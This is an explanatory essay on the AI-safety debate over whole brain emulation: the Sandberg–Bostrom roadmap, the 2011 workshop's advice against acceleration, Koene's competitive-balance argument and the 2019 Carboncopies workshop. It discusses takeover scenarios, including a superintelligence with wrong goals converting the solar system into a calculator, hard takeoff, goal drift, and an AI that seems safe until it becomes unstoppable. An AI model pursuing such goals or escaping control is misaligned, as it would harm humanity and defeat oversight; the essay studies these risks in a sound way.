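# Does speeding up whole brain emulation raise the risk from AI, and is emulation safer than building safe AGI directly?

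## What whole brain emulation is and what is in dispute

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical way to make a machine intelligence by copying an existing brain. Technicians would scan a particular person's brain finely enough to record its neurons and their connections, turn the scan into a software model, and run that model on computers. If the copy were good enough, the program would remember, reason and decide much as the person did. The running copy is called an emulation (older texts say "upload" or "em"). Nobody has emulated a human brain, or faithfully emulated the brain of any animal. That includes the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring map biologists published in 1986.

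Since about 2009, people who worry about advanced AI have disagreed about whole brain emulation. Some hope that emulations will arrive before other human-level AI and will be safer. Others fear that emulation research would mostly help engineers build dangerous AI sooner.

### How an emulation would work

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gives the standard technical description of the idea. The roadmap grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where both worked, with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The workshop covered only feasibility and deferred ethics, personal identity and the effects on society, so the roadmap takes no position on safety.

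Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where one program can stand in for another machine by reproducing its low-level workings. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the chain of causes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it has none.

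The roadmap breaks the work into three capabilities. Scanning means preserving the brain, cutting it into pieces and imaging them all in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Translation turns those images into a model. Software corrects distortions, fills in lost data, traces each neuron from slice to slice, identifies cell types and synapses, and estimates the parameters that determine how each part behaves. Simulation needs computers with enough memory, processing power and internal bandwidth to run the model, along with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

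Sandberg and Bostrom think engineers could emulate a brain without a theory of intelligence. In their view, engineers would need only a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Intelligent behaviour should then emerge from the parts, whether or not anyone understands how. They add that researchers need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test whether a model works. One current dispute is over how much understanding emulation research would produce along the way, and who else could use it.

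The plan also depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the finer workings make no difference to behaviour. Computers have this property, which is why one can reproduce a program from its bits and ignore the individual currents in the chip. If brains lacked it, as turbulent fluids do, emulation would fail. Even if such a level exists, researchers still have to find it. The roadmap lists eleven candidates, adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop.

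| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as modules, with the wiring typical of the species |
| 3. Analogue network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | As above, plus the firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
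| 5. Electrophysiology | As above, plus ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6. Metabolome | As above, plus concentrations of metabolites and signalling chemicals |
| 7. Proteome | As above, plus protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | As above, plus how proteins assemble |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | As above, plus where they sit inside the cell |
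| 10. Single molecules | As above, plus molecular positions and random molecular behaviour |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table require less insight into what the brain is doing but far more computing power. In an informal poll, the workshop's participants settled around levels 4 to 6, which they took to require images with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants hoped coarser models would be enough, and two suspected the first emulations would need elements from level 8 or 9. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and that a full account probably needed level 6 or below. These were the guesses of a small invited group, and nobody has yet settled the question by experiment.

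Success comes in degrees. Researchers might first have only a complete database of a brain's parts, then a model that produces brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep, and then one with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. Only after that does the roadmap reach an "individual brain emulation", which keeps most of the memories and skills of the particular brain that was scanned. This last step matters for safety, since anyone who hopes to trust an emulation because of a person's character needs a copy of that person, not of a generic human. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to work up to human emulation through worms, insects or snails, mice and larger mammals. They suggested training an animal before scanning it, then testing whether the emulation has kept the training.

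A partial brain emulation covers only one region or one feature of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom listed such pieces (a retina, a small circuit of the visual cortex) as milestones that would be useful in themselves. Safety writers later came to see them as a hazard, for reasons that depend on the alternatives to emulation.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether images of dead tissue could reveal how each cell behaves in life. Zanichelli and colleagues still describe that inference as unsolved, but they count recording living brains as a separate capability. They also set a demanding minimum for calling a model an emulation, which includes an accurate connectome (the map of neurons and their connections) and full plasticity (the changes in neurons and connections by which a brain learns). They define a "whole" brain as at least 90% of its neurons.

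### Three routes to human-level machines

Emulation is one of several ways to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do nearly all the mental work that humans can do. Eth (2017) compares three of them in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*.

De novo AI is AI that programmers build without copying a brain, by devising or training algorithms until the result is intelligent. Today's language models are de novo AI, even though the artificial neural networks they use were originally loosely inspired by biology.

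Neuromorphic AI borrows methods from the brain without copying any particular brain. Researchers would learn enough about how the brain computes to reuse its principles, and would fill in the rest with ordinary engineering. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom compared this to passing an exam by copying from a classmate, which can succeed without much understanding of the answers. He preferred a mathematical approach from first principles, because it would be more likely to force programmers to understand what they were making.

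Emulation copies one person's brain in detail. Eth points out that it needs much the same ingredients as neuromorphic AI, computing hardware and neuroscience, but in different proportions. Emulation needs more detailed knowledge of the brain and less conceptual understanding than neuromorphic AI does. A simulation of a generic human brain would fall somewhere between the two.

A system that is more like the human brain is not necessarily safer. Following Bostrom, Eth ranks neuromorphic AI as more dangerous than either de novo AI or whole brain emulation. It would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to fit to any chosen set of values, and it would lack the compassion and other human motives that an emulation might keep from the person it copies.

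### Why the order of arrival might matter

The underlying worry is that machines much more capable than people might have the wrong goals. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. It lists a badly programmed superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, as one such risk. In its example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. This could happen without malice, because the system's goal leaves out nearly everything people care about and nobody is strong enough to stop it. Alignment is the effort to make a system's aims match what people want, or ought to want.

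If some technologies threaten this kind of disaster and others protect against it, the order in which they arrive could decide the outcome. For example, it is better to have the vaccine before the engineered virus. Differential technological development is Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. The Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) applied the idea to emulation (BCI stands for brain–computer interface). Its organisers wanted to find out whether speeding up emulation could produce software minds with human values soon enough to lessen the danger from unaligned AGI.

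### Two questions that people run together

That proposal contains two claims that need separate support. The first is that the world would be safer if emulation arrived before other kinds of AGI. The second is that extra effort on emulation now would make the world safer. People can easily infer the second from the first, because they normally work towards what they want.

The people who first debated emulation as a safety measure gave answers that seem to clash but are compatible, because whether emulation is a safer route to AGI is a separate question from whether to speed it up. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reports an informal poll of workshop participants at Singularity Summit 2009, a conference on the future of AI, in which the vast majority thought that emulation would allow a safer entry into AGI. Participants in another workshop, held after the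 2011 summit, gave their collective best guess that "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech", a passage that readers quote and discuss in *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 30% if de novo AI does and 50% if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that, left alone, emulation has a 10% chance of coming first, de novo AI 80% and neuromorphic AI 10%. The overall risk is the average of the three dangers, each weighted by its chance of coming first:

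0.10 × 10% + 0.80 × 30% + 0.10 × 50% = 30%

Now a well-funded programme doubles emulation's chance to 20%. Its unfinished results are useful to other engineers, however, and raise the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first to 30%, which leaves 50% for de novo AI:

0.20 × 10% + 0.50 × 30% + 0.30 × 50% = 32%

Emulation is still by far the safest technology that could come first, and the programme doubled its chance of doing so, but the total risk rose slightly. If neuromorphic AI's chance had risen only to 15%, the total risk would have fallen to 29%. With these figures, the programme reduces the risk only if it adds more to emulation's chance of coming first than to neuromorphic AI's. Eth's condition is stricter. He favours accelerating emulation where doing so raises its chance of coming first, lowers that of de novo AI and does not raise that of neuromorphic AI. The calculation also leaves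 out time, and a programme that brought every route closer would leave fewer years for work on alignment.

### Who holds which view

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and co-founder of the organisation Carboncopies, wants to speed up emulation and regards it as safer than trying to design a safe AGI. He leads an effort, described in *The future cometh* (2011), to move the functions of minds from brains onto other hardware. Eth agrees that emulation should come first and looks for technologies that would favour it over neuromorphic AI, above all tiny probes that could record from living brains. Anna Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, treats emulation as a temporary stage in which emulated people could help to build the safe AI that comes after them.

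Bostrom expects emulation research to contribute to neuromorphic AI before emulation itself succeeds. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of a chapter of his 2014 book, he thinks emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but finds the overall effect unclear because a second transition, to more powerful AI, would carry its own risk. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, draws on his analysis in its profile *Whole brain emulation* and is unsure whether speeding up emulation would be good.

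Benson-Tilsen (2026) separates the two claims most sharply, in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He believes a true human emulation would greatly help humanity, but he opposes research towards one because AI developers could use the partial emulations made along the way long before the whole was finished. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mostly agrees in the comments, but makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of neurons and their connections, which he thinks does more for alignment than for AI capabilities.

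The 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives less weight to both the hopes and the fears about emulation. It argues that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI, and that early spending on it would barely speed up AGI.

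## The 2011 workshop's case against speeding up emulation

Most of the people who advised against a push to speed up emulation hoped that emulation would arrive first. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, organised the Singularity Summits, and small workshops accompanied them. Salamon reports that an informal poll at the 2009 workshop came out in favour of emulation, but gives neither a count nor the wording of the question.

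Participants' recollections of these workshops fit the poll. One remembered that nearly everyone hoped emulation would come before AGI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. The same participant recalled that the exceptions were people who were trying to build AGI and were not working on making it safe. Another participant thought the hope came mainly from fear of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to something far stronger, and had little to do with optimism about emulation.

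The poll is weak evidence that emulation is safer, because its respondents chose to attend such an event. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the 2011 group turned against speeding up emulation out of distrust for emulated people.

### What the participants estimated

Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague at the institute, wrote a short report on the two-day workshop that followed the 2011 summit. The workshop included an expert elicitation, in which informed people estimate things that nobody can yet measure. Participants estimated the chance of a "win", a good long-run outcome for humanity, if a given kind of machine intelligence came first. They also considered whether humanity should speed up the technologies that emulation needs.

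Readers who discussed the report online quoted one of these estimates, a roughly 14% chance of a win if de novo AI came first, but no matching figures for emulation or neuromorphic AI. The 14% covers all de novo AI, including "Friendly AI", the institute's name for AI deliberately and reliably designed to have goals that are good for people. The institute's researchers expected a superintelligence with the wrong goals to almost always end in disaster. If the participants shared that expectation, the 14% is mostly their guess at the chance that the first de novo AI would have suitable goals.

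Two of those readers thought even this was too hopeful. One wondered whether the participants had counted partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and leaves out everything else people value. If only some had, their average has no clear meaning.

The participants also left with unanswered questions, some of which appear in *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a survey of strategic problems in AI safety. They asked how strongly neuroscience contributes to AI rather than to emulation, and whether there was any safe way to make emulations without the work turning into neuromorphic AI. They also asked how hard it would be to create Friendly AI, and how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on it slowly. Any advice about speeding up emulation depends heavily on the answers about neuroscience, so the participants regarded part of the basis for their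 own advice as unsettled.

### From hoping for emulation to advising against a push

The workshop's case started from the view that the world would have better prospects if emulation came first. Salamon had argued for this elsewhere, chiefly because emulated researchers running at high speed could spend far longer on AI safety than biological ones.

Salamon and Muehlhauser reported that neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. A person close to the workshops later explained that everyone would have welcomed faithful emulations, but the neuroscience needed for them arrives in pieces, and the easier pieces might be enough to build a dangerous brain-like AI first.

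One reader of the report doubted this ordering. The reader agreed that simulated neurons will certainly exist before simulated brains, but argued that neurons are only components. The gap in difficulty between making them and building a mind from them might be as large as the gap between making transistors and building an AI. Another reader replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence, unlike transistors, and that engineers have a working brain to show them how the parts fit together. Some of the brain's subsystems are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those long before a whole brain.

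The reply gives good reasons to expect useful brain-like components early, but weaker reasons to expect a general intelligence early, since someone would still have to work out which components matter and how to combine them without copying the brain's whole arrangement. How much emulation research would advance other AI is an empirical question, and the 2011 group could only guess at the answer.

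The group thought emulation would be safer if achieved, but that work toward it could lead to something dangerous first, so it decided based on timing. Salamon and Muehlhauser called timelines the most important "tiebreaker". They wrote that pushing on emulation technology "would, if anything, cause machine superintelligence to be created sooner", which seemed worse, all else equal. On that basis they advised against a push, "despite many shortcomings in the design of this expert elicitation".

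"If anything" concerns only the direction of the timing effect. That is enough for a tiebreaker if the other considerations balance, but if they do not, the size of the effect matters too.

### The argument as a sum

The group's reasoning becomes easier to test when written as a sum. Leaving neuromorphic AI out at first, a push has this effect on the chance of a good outcome:

Net effect = (rise in the chance that emulation comes first) × (gain in the chance of a good outcome if it does) − (years by which superintelligence comes sooner) × (loss per year)

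Suppose a large research programme raises the chance that emulation comes first by two percentage points and brings superintelligence forward by half a year on average. Suppose also that a good outcome is 15 points more likely if emulation comes first than if de novo AI does (29% rather than the workshop's 14%), and that each lost year lowers the chance of a good outcome by one point. All these numbers except the 14% are invented.

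0.02 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.003 − 0.005 = −0.002

The programme lowers the chance of a good outcome by a fifth of a percentage point, even though emulation is twice as safe as the alternative. The reason is that the benefit arrives only in the one future in fifty where the programme changes the winner, while the average cost of haste is spread over all of them. Changing any one input far enough, with the others fixed, reverses the result:

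| Input | Assumed value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance that emulation comes first | 2 points | 3.3 points |
| Gain in the chance of a good outcome if it does | 15 points | 25 points |
| Time by which superintelligence comes sooner | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| Loss for each year sooner | 1 point | 0.6 points |

An error of only about a factor of 1.7 in each input would flip the sign, and nobody knows any of the inputs that precisely.

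To allow for spillover, the sum must also subtract the rise in neuromorphic AI's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much worse it is than de novo AI. If it is five points worse (a 9% chance of a good outcome against 14%) and the programme raises its chance of coming first by three points, the result is

0.02 × 0.15 − 0.03 × 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.01 = −0.0035

If the programme instead raises neuromorphic AI's chance by six points, the gain from emulation and the loss from neuromorphic AI are both 0.003 and cancel. Only the timing term remains, so the total is −0.005. The word "tiebreaker" fits this case. With these figures, the programme's effect on the order of arrival becomes harmful only if it adds more than three times as much to neuromorphic AI's chance as to emulation's. Someone who expects little spillover should therefore not treat the question as a tie, and has to estimate the timing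 cost directly.

Salamon was least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. In a talk on the subject, Salamon said emulation depends on computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the modelling needed to interpret the images. Hardware is hard to influence from outside, and engineers were already automating imaging, so extra research money would probably most help computational neuroscience, the most likely bottleneck. But progress in any of these inputs also speeds up brain-like AI, so the same spending would do harm as well as good.

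The inputs also depend on one another, so it is risky to choose them one at a time. The programme could advance superintelligence by half a year on average if some kind of brain-based machine would come first in 20% of futures and the programme brought it forward by two and a half years in each of them. If de novo AI is almost certain to come first, and brain-based machines do so in only 4% of futures, the same programme advances superintelligence by about a tenth of a year on average, provided it does nothing for de novo AI. The harm from earlier arrival then falls to a tenth of a percentage point. However, if brain-based machines are that unlikely to come first, the programme would also struggle to add two points to emulation's chance of doing so.

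### What an "if it comes first" estimate measures

The elicitation has another problem, which better wording or a larger group would not fix. People who estimate the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first are describing the futures in which that happens, and those futures are unusual in other ways. In particular, emulation is more likely to come first if de novo AI is very hard to build, and a long wait for AI also leaves more time to make it safe.

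Comparing futures where emulation comes first with those where it doesn't can mislead. Suppose that de novo AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a good outcome has a 10% chance in the easy case and a 30% chance in the hard one, whatever comes first. Emulation comes first 2% of the time in the easy case and 18% of the time in the hard one. A good outcome then occurs in 28% of the futures where emulation comes first and about 19% of the others. Emulation does not cause this nine-point difference, which arises because it comes first more often in the hard case. Speeding up emulation so that it came first in the easy case would leave the chance of a good outcome at 10%.

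So the 15-point gain in the calculation must count only the improvement that emulation itself causes, and estimates like the participants' can overstate it. The figure for neuromorphic AI may be wrong in the same way. The error mostly favours emulation, so the group's caution is somewhat easier to defend than the raw estimates suggest.

Outsiders could read the conclusion and the tiebreaker, but not the arguments that led each participant to a particular estimate. When the report appeared, the institute acknowledged that it had published almost none of its work on strategy, despite many hours of discussion with the Future of Humanity Institute.

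### Whether earlier is worse

The timing argument is based on the idea that alignment work needs time and that the world would be better prepared for a later superintelligence. This is plausible but incomplete, because the argument holds only if the programme speeds up dangerous AI more than it speeds up the means of making AI safe.

In a simple model, each year there is a 1% chance that someone completes a safe superintelligence and a 6% chance that someone completes a dangerous one, and whichever comes first determines the future. The safe one has a 1 in 7 chance of coming first, or about 14%. Raising both rates by a tenth brings the first superintelligence sooner, on average, but doesn't change the 14%. Raising only the dangerous rate, from 6% to 6.5%, lowers the safe one's chance to 13.3%.

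One reader of the workshop report made a related point. If a catastrophe is going to happen anyway, speeding it up does not make it more likely, and if the world has avoided catastrophe so far, one could still happen later. Only a successful safe AI would end the danger. On this view, a year of delay is valuable because of the safety work people do in that year, so its value depends on how many people are working on alignment and whether they are making progress.

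Each year of delay also exposes the world to other hazards, such as engineered pandemics, and those losses count against whatever the year adds to preparation. Some people argue that emulation is less dangerous if it comes early, because early emulations would run on weaker computers and so would change the world more gradually. These considerations could shrink the loss from each year of speedup, or even turn it into a gain. Salamon and Muehlhauser write only that sooner timelines "would seem to" lower the chance of a win, which is compatible with either possibility.

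### The same argument against other AI research

Soon after the report appeared, a reader asked whether its reasoning also implied that humanity should not speed up de novo AI. The report's defenders agreed immediately. If bringing superintelligence closer is bad, it is bad whether the work is in neuroscience or computer science. The case against speeding up de novo AI is stronger, because that work offers no offsetting chance of producing a trustworthy emulation.

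Muehlhauser and Salamon set out the broader position in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI until they far exceed human ability. The chapter recommends ways to make a controlled explosion more likely than an uncontrolled one, above all by advancing AI safety research faster than AI capabilities research. This is differential technological development applied to AI. The 2011 advice on emulation applies the same principle, so it does not depend on any special suspicion of neuroscience.

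The principle is hard to apply. The reader who had raised the question worked on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), but had mostly stopped because the results seemed to help unsafe AI as much as safe AI. Another participant objected that decision theory is part of the theory of safe AI, and that failure was certain if everyone stopped developing that theory. The same problem applies to emulation, since almost any result that brings a safe machine closer can also help someone build an unsafe one.

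The exchange also made clear that the 2011 workshop advised only against accelerating emulation technology as a whole, leaving open whether some parts of the work deserved support. The reader suggested looking for topics within emulation that contribute least to neuromorphic AI, and thought these would be easier to find than topics in AI that help only safe systems. Other possibilities were research that favours Friendly AI over de novo AI in general, and intelligence amplification, which means making biological people smarter.

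The 2011 workshop did not settle the question. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes the fear that the neuroscience of emulation might advance AGI without helping safety, and notes that no consensus formed. Earlier discussions had generally assumed that emulation was far off, with wide uncertainty about AGI. By 2023 many people expected AGI sooner, and some were reconsidering emulation for that reason.

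If de novo AI is close, speeding up emulation can bring superintelligence forward only a little, so the harm that decided the workshop against it in 2011 is smaller. But emulation also has less time to arrive first, so the benefit of speeding it up is smaller unless it can be made much faster.

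## Koene's case that emulation is safer than building safe AGI

Randal Koene reached the opposite conclusion from the 2011 workshop. In "Embracing Competitive Balance", a chapter of the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, he wrote that there "may be little to lose by purposefully accelerating work on WBE". Like Muehlhauser and Salamon, who wrote a chapter on the intelligence explosion in the same book, Koene fears a superintelligence with the wrong goals, but he doubts that anyone can design one with the right goals. He would rather make people able to compete with a superintelligence.

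### Why he expects biological humans to fall behind

Koene starts from "universal Darwinism", the idea that competition and selection happen everywhere, even among lifeless things. When a small, dense asteroid hits a large, porous one, one is more likely to survive intact, and he counts that as selection. He sees no purpose behind the process. He thinks people's goals come from evolved drives and acquired tastes, and that reason only helps them get what they already want.

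Any mind that lasts therefore needs a reward mechanism that makes it prefer some outcomes to others and keeps it trying to survive. In *Embracing competitive developments*, an early abstract of the chapter, Koene calls this the strongest requirement for a thinking entity. A mind clever enough to rewrite its own rewards could lose this mechanism. Suzanne Gildert, a co-founder of Carboncopies, argued that such a mind might see every outcome as equally good and then do nothing, end its own existence or lose out to rivals with stronger drives. Human minds may occupy one of a few narrow zones in which an intelligence can survive, so most changes to them could be dangerous.

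Koene thinks that staying the same is also dangerous, because of what he calls the cosmic dominance theorem. A mind suited to one environment is not automatically suited to others, so a long series of new environments will eliminate more and more kinds of mind. Minds that can redesign themselves will adapt faster than those that rely on mutation and natural selection, and will end up influencing most of the space and time that any intelligence influences. People who depend on biological brains will adapt slowly. The argument is informal and concerns the very long run, so it is little help in predicting who will prevail in the decades around the arrival of AGI.

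### Substrate-independent minds

A substrate-independent mind is one that can move from one kind of physical hardware to another, for example from a brain to a computer. Koene counts at least six technological routes to such minds and considers emulation the most conservative. A more efficient method would rewrite the mind to suit its new hardware, as a compiler does with a program, but nobody understands the mind well enough to do that.

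Koene considers emulation feasible because he sees it largely as a problem of collecting data. Researchers can test their tools on a few cultured neurons and scale up from there. Other neuroscientists want many of the same tools. An emulation would also give access to every operation in the mind, so its owner could try a small change, watch the effects and undo it. Koene hopes people could improve their abilities, and even their reward functions, this way without losing the will to survive.

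In 2012, Koene contrasted this plan with AGI, for which he saw no proven route. That comparison is much weaker now, because AI built from scratch has advanced rapidly since then, while nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain.

In a reply that Eden and colleagues printed after the chapter, Philip Rubin doubted that copying a brain would be that simple. He asked how one would emulate a chair. A person sits on it, a mouse might shelter under it and an elephant might crush it, so what matters about the chair depends on who is using it. Reverse engineering a radio requires some idea of what radios are for, and a brain has functions at many levels, from single neurons to a person's neighbourhood and culture. Rubin was still optimistic about understanding the brain, but was frustrated that forward-looking writers neglected things like meaning, embodiment and context.

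Rubin's reply does not discuss AI risk, but it bears on safety because Koene's plan needs a copy that keeps the person's character, and a model can match the neurons in a scan without reproducing that character. Koene could answer, as the 2008 roadmap does, that higher-level properties would emerge from a good enough copy of the parts. Researchers would still have to check whether the copy was good enough, and Koene's foundation, Carboncopies (2025), now regards building and validating models, rather than collecting data, as the main bottleneck.

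### The comparison with safe AGI

Koene's case against relying on a "friendly" AGI has these premises:

1. People have strong reasons to build AGI, because machines that learn are useful, so the work will continue.
2. Safe development would require every group to accept oversight, and to halt its current projects and modify them. In 2012, he saw nobody even trying to bring this about.
3. Nobody knows which goals would make an AGI friendly, or how to keep those goals fixed in a machine that learns.
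4. Engineers have never written very complex software without flaws, many of them serious, and a friendly AGI would have to be free of them.
5. Even a friendly AGI that worked would put a "glass ceiling" over humanity, since people could never take part in, or perhaps understand, what the greater intelligence did next.
6. People cannot control a much more advanced intelligence, but they can decide how far to enhance themselves.
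7. Early emulations would have human minds, so others could understand them and partly predict what they would do.

Koene concludes that people should speed up emulation and merge with their own tools. His argument depends heavily on the premise that an AGI that can adapt but has an unchangeable friendly goal is an "oxymoron". He argues that if designers restrict what an AGI can learn, it will not be able to handle every new danger, and he compares being in its care to being on a prison ship adrift in space. If they let it learn freely, its goals will drift through learning or through accidents such as cosmic radiation flipping a bit in its memory.

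Koene's claim is too strong. A chess program can learn from millions of games without changing the rule that scores a win, because that rule sits outside the part of the program that learns. His argument is stronger for systems that acquire their goals through training, since the process that teaches them facts can also change their goals. Random bit flips are his weakest example, because engineers already use error-correcting memory to catch them.

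Several of Koene's objections to building safe AGI also apply to emulation. It would need enormously complex software, which would have flaws too. Emulated people would go on learning, and if they experimented with their own reward functions, as Koene suggests, their goals could drift further than any biological person's. His case that emulation is safer therefore depends on drift and error doing less damage there, which he attributes to the number of minds involved.

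### The balance of intelligence

Koene points out that no single person today can dominate everyone else, because others of similar intelligence would quickly respond. He generalises this into a hypothesis named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must keep running to stay in the same place. He argues that with enough adaptable agents of similar intelligence, competition and collaboration between them preserve the leaders' relative strengths. If one agent pulls ahead, the others can work together to restrain it until they catch up. Such a system could tolerate drift in any one mind's goals.

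Koene admits that balances sometimes break, and must break when circumstances change enough. He was unsure whether a very fast AI takeoff would break this one, because the leading system's need for hardware and energy might slow it down. He expected emulations to be less prone to a sudden takeoff, because nobody designed the human brain to improve itself by building its successors. But his chapter also notes that emulations, like AI, could grow quickly through faster computers, more memory and cheap copying. An emulation that benefits more from these can keep up with AI better, but its human origin is then less reassuring.

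The hypothesis also takes for granted that the agents are similar, which is what emulation is supposed to achieve. A balance needs them to improve at similar rates as well as to start from similar levels. Suppose that AI and emulated people start out equally capable, but AI doubles its ability every year while emulated people improve by half. After ten years, the ratio between them is

(2 ÷ 1.5)¹⁰ ≈ 18

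The emulated people would then be about 58 times as capable as anyone who had not improved, but still far behind the AI. These growth rates are invented, and scarce resources could hold the leader back, as Koene suggests. Without such a limit, even a modest difference in growth rates would end the balance.

### The 2019 workshop

At an online workshop held by Carboncopies in March 2019, Koene put these questions to three people who knew the field. The questions in the programme, *Whole Brain Emulation and AI Safety*, included whether an emulation could improve itself as fast as a runaway AI and whether merging humans with machines would make AI safer. The programme also criticised people who warn about runaway emulations for never making the scenario clear.

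According to *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), a summary by a Carboncopies board member, Koene opened by listing ways emulation might make things worse. He asked whether a lone bad actor, once emulated, might come to rule everyone else, and whether the research might reveal the insights needed for a dangerous superintelligence.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of organisations that study existential risk, disagreed with Koene most directly. Tallinn doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, and said that little could have helped horses stay competitive with cars. He also gave a scenario of the kind the programme had asked for, in which there might be highly capable emulations that are not quite human, and giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. Emulation could then start a takeoff of its own. Tallinn wanted more coordination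 between researchers, which Koene's 2012 chapter had treated as out of reach.

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, was closer to Koene. He pointed out that even if building AGI is better than not building it, safe AGI may not be easier to build than dangerous AGI. That supports Koene's pessimism about friendly AGI. Sandberg also wanted the dangers of AI to become apparent early, while the systems were still manageable. He thought the worst case was an AI that worked reasonably well until it suddenly became dangerous and nobody could stop it. He and Koene concluded that emulation research would not necessarily advance AI much, since it could succeed by reproducing low-level processes without explaining the brain's algorithms. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* takes the opposite view, because researchers would make partial emulations along the way.

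Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, was more worried about the AI already in use, which he said companies and governments mostly applied to "selling, spying, and killing". He wanted democratic control of AI and more spending on things like medicine and education. He thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and that engineered systems would be better. Koene had said nearly the same in 2012, but found it reassuring because a mind that is hard to improve is less likely to run out of control. But if Goertzel is right, emulated people would probably lose the race with engineered AI that Koene wants them to enter.

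### Who the balance would protect

Koene grants in his chapter that the balance "serves those who are the dominant species involved", and that people must therefore stay among them. Anyone who declines to become a substrate-independent mind is choosing to be less competitive, he writes, and "the consequences follow". He compares people who hope to control a superior intelligence to laboratory mice that regard the experimenter as their tool. People who remained biological would be in much the same position relative to enhanced emulations.

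Biological people might still be safe if emulated people cared about them. Early emulations would remember their families and friends and would have grown up under human laws. But that protection comes from sympathy and institutions, and the balance among competing minds adds to it only if some of those minds take the side of biological people.

Competition could also erode human values. Suppose that 1% of emulated people give up something that takes time, such as friendship, and their numbers therefore grow 5% faster each year than everyone else's. They would make up half the population after about 94 years and 90% after another 45, even if most people disliked the result. Gildert's idea of narrow survivable zones offers a counterargument, since minds that changed too much might fail, leaving those close to the human original. But such failures would preserve only the traits that help a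 mind survive. Emulated people could agree to forbid certain changes, but that would require the kind of worldwide agreement that Koene considers unrealistic for AI.

Koene disagrees with supporters of friendly AGI partly about what counts as a good outcome. He wants the patterns of thought and experience that make up a person to take part in whatever comes next. By that standard, a friendly AGI that kept everyone alive and prosperous would still fail, because of the glass ceiling. Someone who mainly wants to avoid extinction or enslavement would call the same outcome a success. For that person, the 2012 argument shows at most that emulation could keep some humans competitive. Whether emulation would also be safer depends on how those humans behaved.

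Koene's best reply is that the alternative to emulation is bad. If AI development will continue whatever anyone does, and nobody can guarantee a friendly AGI, then biological people will eventually face much more capable machines alone. Emulated people would at least understand some of what those machines were doing and might be able to oppose them. Koene can also answer Tallinn's comparison with horses, because emulated people might connect AI directly to their own minds and become more capable as AI improved, whereas horses could not add engines to themselves.

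The reply works only if emulation arrives early enough, and Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first human emulation to take decades. The reply also requires the human part of a merged mind to keep directing the rest. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that even slimmed-down emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, the AI would do nearly all the useful thinking, and its goals would matter as much as they did before the merger.

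### Koene's more recent work

The foundation's December 2025 newsletter bases its case for emulation on neuroscience and medicine. The foundation hopes, for example, that doctors could try treatments for epilepsy or depression on a model of the patient's brain first. The newsletter does not repeat the argument about competing with AI.

If what matters is future experience, an emulation that behaved like a person but felt nothing would not be a way to take part in the future. In 2025, Koene presented a theory in which the first-person point of view arises in any system that consciously models the world, with a model of itself at the centre. On this theory, a faithful emulation would have subjective experience without anything added, though Koene does not claim to explain the particular feel of individual sensations.

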